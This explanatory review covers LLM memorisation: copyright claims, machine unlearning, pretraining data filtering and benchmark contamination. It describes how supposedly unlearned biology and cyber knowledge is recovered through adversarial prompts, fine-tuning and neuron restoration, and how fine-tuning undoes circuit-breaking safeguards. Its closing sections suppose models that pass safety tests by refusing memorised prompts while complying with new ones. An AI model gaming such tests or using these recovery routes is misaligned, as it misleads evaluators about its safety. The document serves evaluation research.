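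The opposing view is that encoding is enough, in line with Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that a memorised work is in the model before anyone prompts it. The US Copyright Office has taken a similar position, reasoning that parameters are fixed in a physical medium and so is anything they contain. On this view the answer doesn't depend on the prompt, but a court would still have to decide how strongly a model must encode a passage. For *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, the choice of legal test could decide whether the memorised 68.5% of the text counts or only the 12.3% that was realistically extractable verbatim.

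Some scholars reject both positions. Adi Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the picture appears only after a separate system interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no such system, because the model generates the text itself. Their reply is convincing for long passages that the prompt didn't supply. When Google published Gemma 3's memorisation rates, it added that it did not mean that a model contains a copy of its training data.

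If a model is legally a copy, making it can infringe copyright even if nobody extracts the work, and each download makes another copy. Developers of open-weight models would therefore face more liability than companies that keep their models private. A developer could still argue that the copying was trivial, particularly if good safeguards made the work hard to extract, or that it was fair use. Some plaintiffs, including The New York Times, have asked courts to order models destroyed.

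Even so, recovering one book from a model doesn't show that the model contains copies of everything it trained on. Lemley and Cooper point out that Llama 3.1 70B is far too small to store all its training data without loss. Richard Kadrey is the first named plaintiff in a case against Meta, whose Llama models trained on his novel *Sandman Slim*. The *Harry Potter* extraction is not evidence that Llama contains a copy of Kadrey's book.

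## Claims about forgotten knowledge and contaminated tests

Some judgements about AI safety also depend on what a model has retained. A developer may claim that a model no longer retains private or dangerous information, or that its test score reflects ability rather than recall of the answers. Testers check both claims with a limited set of questions, and the result can depend on which questions they use.

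### What unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without harming its other abilities. Retraining the model without that data would achieve this, but it would take a lot of compute. Most unlearning methods instead fine-tune the trained model, for example by penalising it for producing the answers that should be removed.

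Testers then usually ask a fixed set of questions about the deleted material. Two common tests are TOFU, which has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions related to dangerous uses of biology and cybersecurity. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), these tests don't adapt to the model or the unlearning method, and no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes forgotten knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

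### Recovering facts about invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model on all of TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods to it (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026). The two methods that add material to the model's input without changing its parameters scored close to zero on the standard test when the model had to forget 20 authors. Most of the four methods that fine-tune the model again did well.

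These four methods should have removed the answers to 40 questions about two authors, and the researchers next tried to recover those answers. A second language model wrote prompts of eight general types and revised them when they failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. In the table, forget quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the deleted questions resembles that of a model never trained on them, and the best score is 1.

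| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Recovered, all prompt types | Recovered, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.5% | |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

Unlearning clearly left some facts in the model. One response repeated, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which no model could have guessed. The recovery percentages are less certain. The automatic scoring agreed with a human checker on only seven of ten responses, and it counted one response as a recovery even though the response gave the wrong profession for both parents. The automatic scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924), but this doesn't rule out such errors, because a wrong answer can reuse most of the wording of the right one.

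The recovery test also did not run the same prompts on a model that had never trained on these authors, which would have shown how many "recoveries" were guesses. The study's main example of a recovered fact is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. If the comparison model had scored zero, NPO would have removed about a sixth of the measurable knowledge (14.7 of 87.5 percentage points), but if it had scored 60%, NPO would have removed more than half (14.7 of 27.5).

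A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, cited the result to claim that 70–80% of confidential information still leaks and that current AI privacy protection has huge holes. It doesn't mention that the information was about invented people or that all the results came from one small model. Real personal details may appear in many documents and in different forms, so their recovery rate could be higher or lower. Gupta and colleagues say researchers need to test real data and other models before generalising the result.

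### Why passing one test isn't enough

As with extraction, a failed prompt doesn't show that the information is gone, because another kind of prompt may recover it. After the unlearning method RMU was applied, for example, multiple-choice questions recovered 70% of the answers and text-completion prompts recovered 95%. Unlearning methods also left different answers exposed. Gupta and colleagues compared how much information leaked after each method on the same question and prompt type, and found correlations between methods of −0.02 to 0.29.

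The researchers also asked the models the 40 questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and counted only 2.95% of the responses as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But for this test they switched to measuring leakage by word overlap with the reference answer, and they gave no rate for the model before unlearning. If they compared Arabic responses with English reference answers, even a correct response would not have counted as a leak.

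Evidence from inside models also suggests that much unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examines public models that developers had tried to make forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP, and finds that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. Some models scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing, when they had to choose a lettered option. But when the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed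 answers back to first place.

The same report describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on others that the models couldn't have worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A low score before fine-tuning would therefore have been poor evidence that an open-weight model was safe to release. Suppression can still be useful in a commercial product whose users can't change the parameters, although it may fail against a new kind of prompt.

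Removing one fact may also not be enough if a model can infer it from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related knowledge left in a model could substantially weaken unlearning even when the target fact seemed to be gone. Testing only with direct questions about that fact would miss this.

### Removing hazardous text before training

A developer can also leave documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker filter used a classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage.

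O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, which ask about relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the full list. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and the researchers saw no overall loss of ability in other subjects.

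To test how long the effect lasted, they fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, called circuit breaking, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

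More training might still teach the models the missing knowledge. The experiment ended after the attack had used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, but they didn't measure how much text an attacker would need.

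Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that further training can overcome filtering, using medical text as a stand-in for hazardous material. When they combined filtering with training that made a 1-billion-parameter model worse at predicting medical text, the model needed over 20 times as many tokens of that text to predict it as well as an unfiltered model did, compared with filtering alone.

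Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models performed well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A claim that a filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore be misleading about a product that can search the web, even if it is true of the model alone.

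The benefits of filtering may not extend to other kinds of harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that these weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

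Filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who studied models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones. The 2026 paper leaves open whether such findings apply to models trained on biological sequences.

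### How test questions enter the training data

A model can also seem more capable than it is because its training data contained the test. Developers collect web pages and code on a huge scale, and these may include published benchmarks. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four forms of this contamination: the exact question, a paraphrase, the document the question came from, and an online discussion of the benchmark. Searching for exact overlaps can miss the last three.

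Contamination doesn't always raise a model's score, because the model may memorise a test item without using it to answer the question. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that when test items were planted in training data, larger models and more repetitions increased the use of memorised items. Training on paraphrased items can also raise scores, although the Hubble models gained nothing on MMLU from it. Contamination may also affect some questions more than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists.

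A simple way to estimate the effect is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores:

estimated inflation = score on published questions − score on new questions

Comparing a model's scores on published and new questions measures contamination only if the two sets are equally difficult. Suppose a model scores 85% on the published questions and 75% on the new ones. If the new questions are hard enough to lower any model's score by four points, contamination can explain only six of the ten points.

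The company Scale AI made such a comparison with GSM1K, a new set of school mathematics problems similar in style and difficulty to the benchmark GSM8K. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that some of the most advanced models did about equally well on both, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new problems. Models that gave the text of GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between the two scores. A correction calculated for one model would therefore be wrong for another, even on the same benchmark.

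### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model has to fix a fault in the code, and its fix must pass tests that the model can't see. The original fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the two reasons.

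OpenAI looked for contamination by having its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The GPT-5.2 example is the least convincing, because the model received a hint that a function shouldn't query a database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer might have written the same fix from that hint. Memorisation is by far the best explanation for the other two examples, in which Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its solution from little more than an identification number.

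OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, or how much lower the models' scores would be without recall. The published evidence therefore shows that all three developers' models had seen some of the tasks, but not that most of their recent improvement came from memorisation.

The faulty tests affected scores in the opposite direction. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, usually tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 based on o3's failures.

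Memorisation can help a model pass a faulty test. One task required a specific parameter name that the problem description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that had never seen the project could have written working code and still failed. Neither that failure nor a pass based on recall would fairly measure programming ability.

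OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix exactly. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so low contamination didn't make the benchmark's scores reliable.

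### Do models merely recite?

None of these studies shows that language models only recite what they have read, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from evidence of contamination. A model can recall one answer and work out another, and its dependence on training text varies between tasks. The models that did equally well on GSM8K and GSM1K, for example, weren't relying on having seen the published problems.

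AI systems also proved open problems in mathematics in 2026, and computers checked some of the proofs. There were no published solutions to copy. The systems may well have recalled earlier theorems and techniques, as mathematicians do, but combining them into a new proof is more than recitation. These results refute the general claim that models only recite. They don't show how much of a particular model's score on an old benchmark comes from memorisation, or that smaller models can also produce new proofs.

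Overstating memorisation can lead evaluators to underestimate dangerous abilities. If a model does well on a cyberattack test whose solutions are online, and an evaluator dismisses the score as recall, the model might still be able to carry out unpublished attacks. Only new tasks would reveal this. On a test of hazardous facts, recall is itself the dangerous ability, so evidence that the model memorised the answers is no reason to discount its score.

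Understating memorisation can make a model seem safer than it is. Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and developers may train a model to refuse the same published requests that the tests use. The model could then score well by refusing familiar wording but still comply with new requests of the same kind.

### Are safety tests in the training data?

No published study appears to have measured how often prompts from well-known safety tests occur in the training data of current models. The available evidence is indirect. *HARC* (2026), which presents a safety training method, checked its training sets against the tests it used. One set covered the same topics as the tests but contained none of the exact prompts. The check did not cover the web text used to train the underlying models, and a search for exact prompts would miss paraphrases.

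*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares models' scores on published safety tests with their scores on newly generated ones. For individual refusal tests, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.68. A low correlation means the published test is a poor guide to how models rank on the new one. Contamination could be the cause, but the two tests may also cover different harms or use different scoring. A high correlation doesn't rule out contamination, because the correlation would stay the same if memorisation raised every model's score on the published test by ten points.

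If a model's training data is public, as OLMo's is, researchers could search it for the test prompts and paraphrases of them. They could then compare how often the model refuses those prompts with how often it refuses new ones on the same subjects. For a closed model, outsiders could run only the comparison, and a gap in refusal rates might still come from differences between the two sets of prompts.
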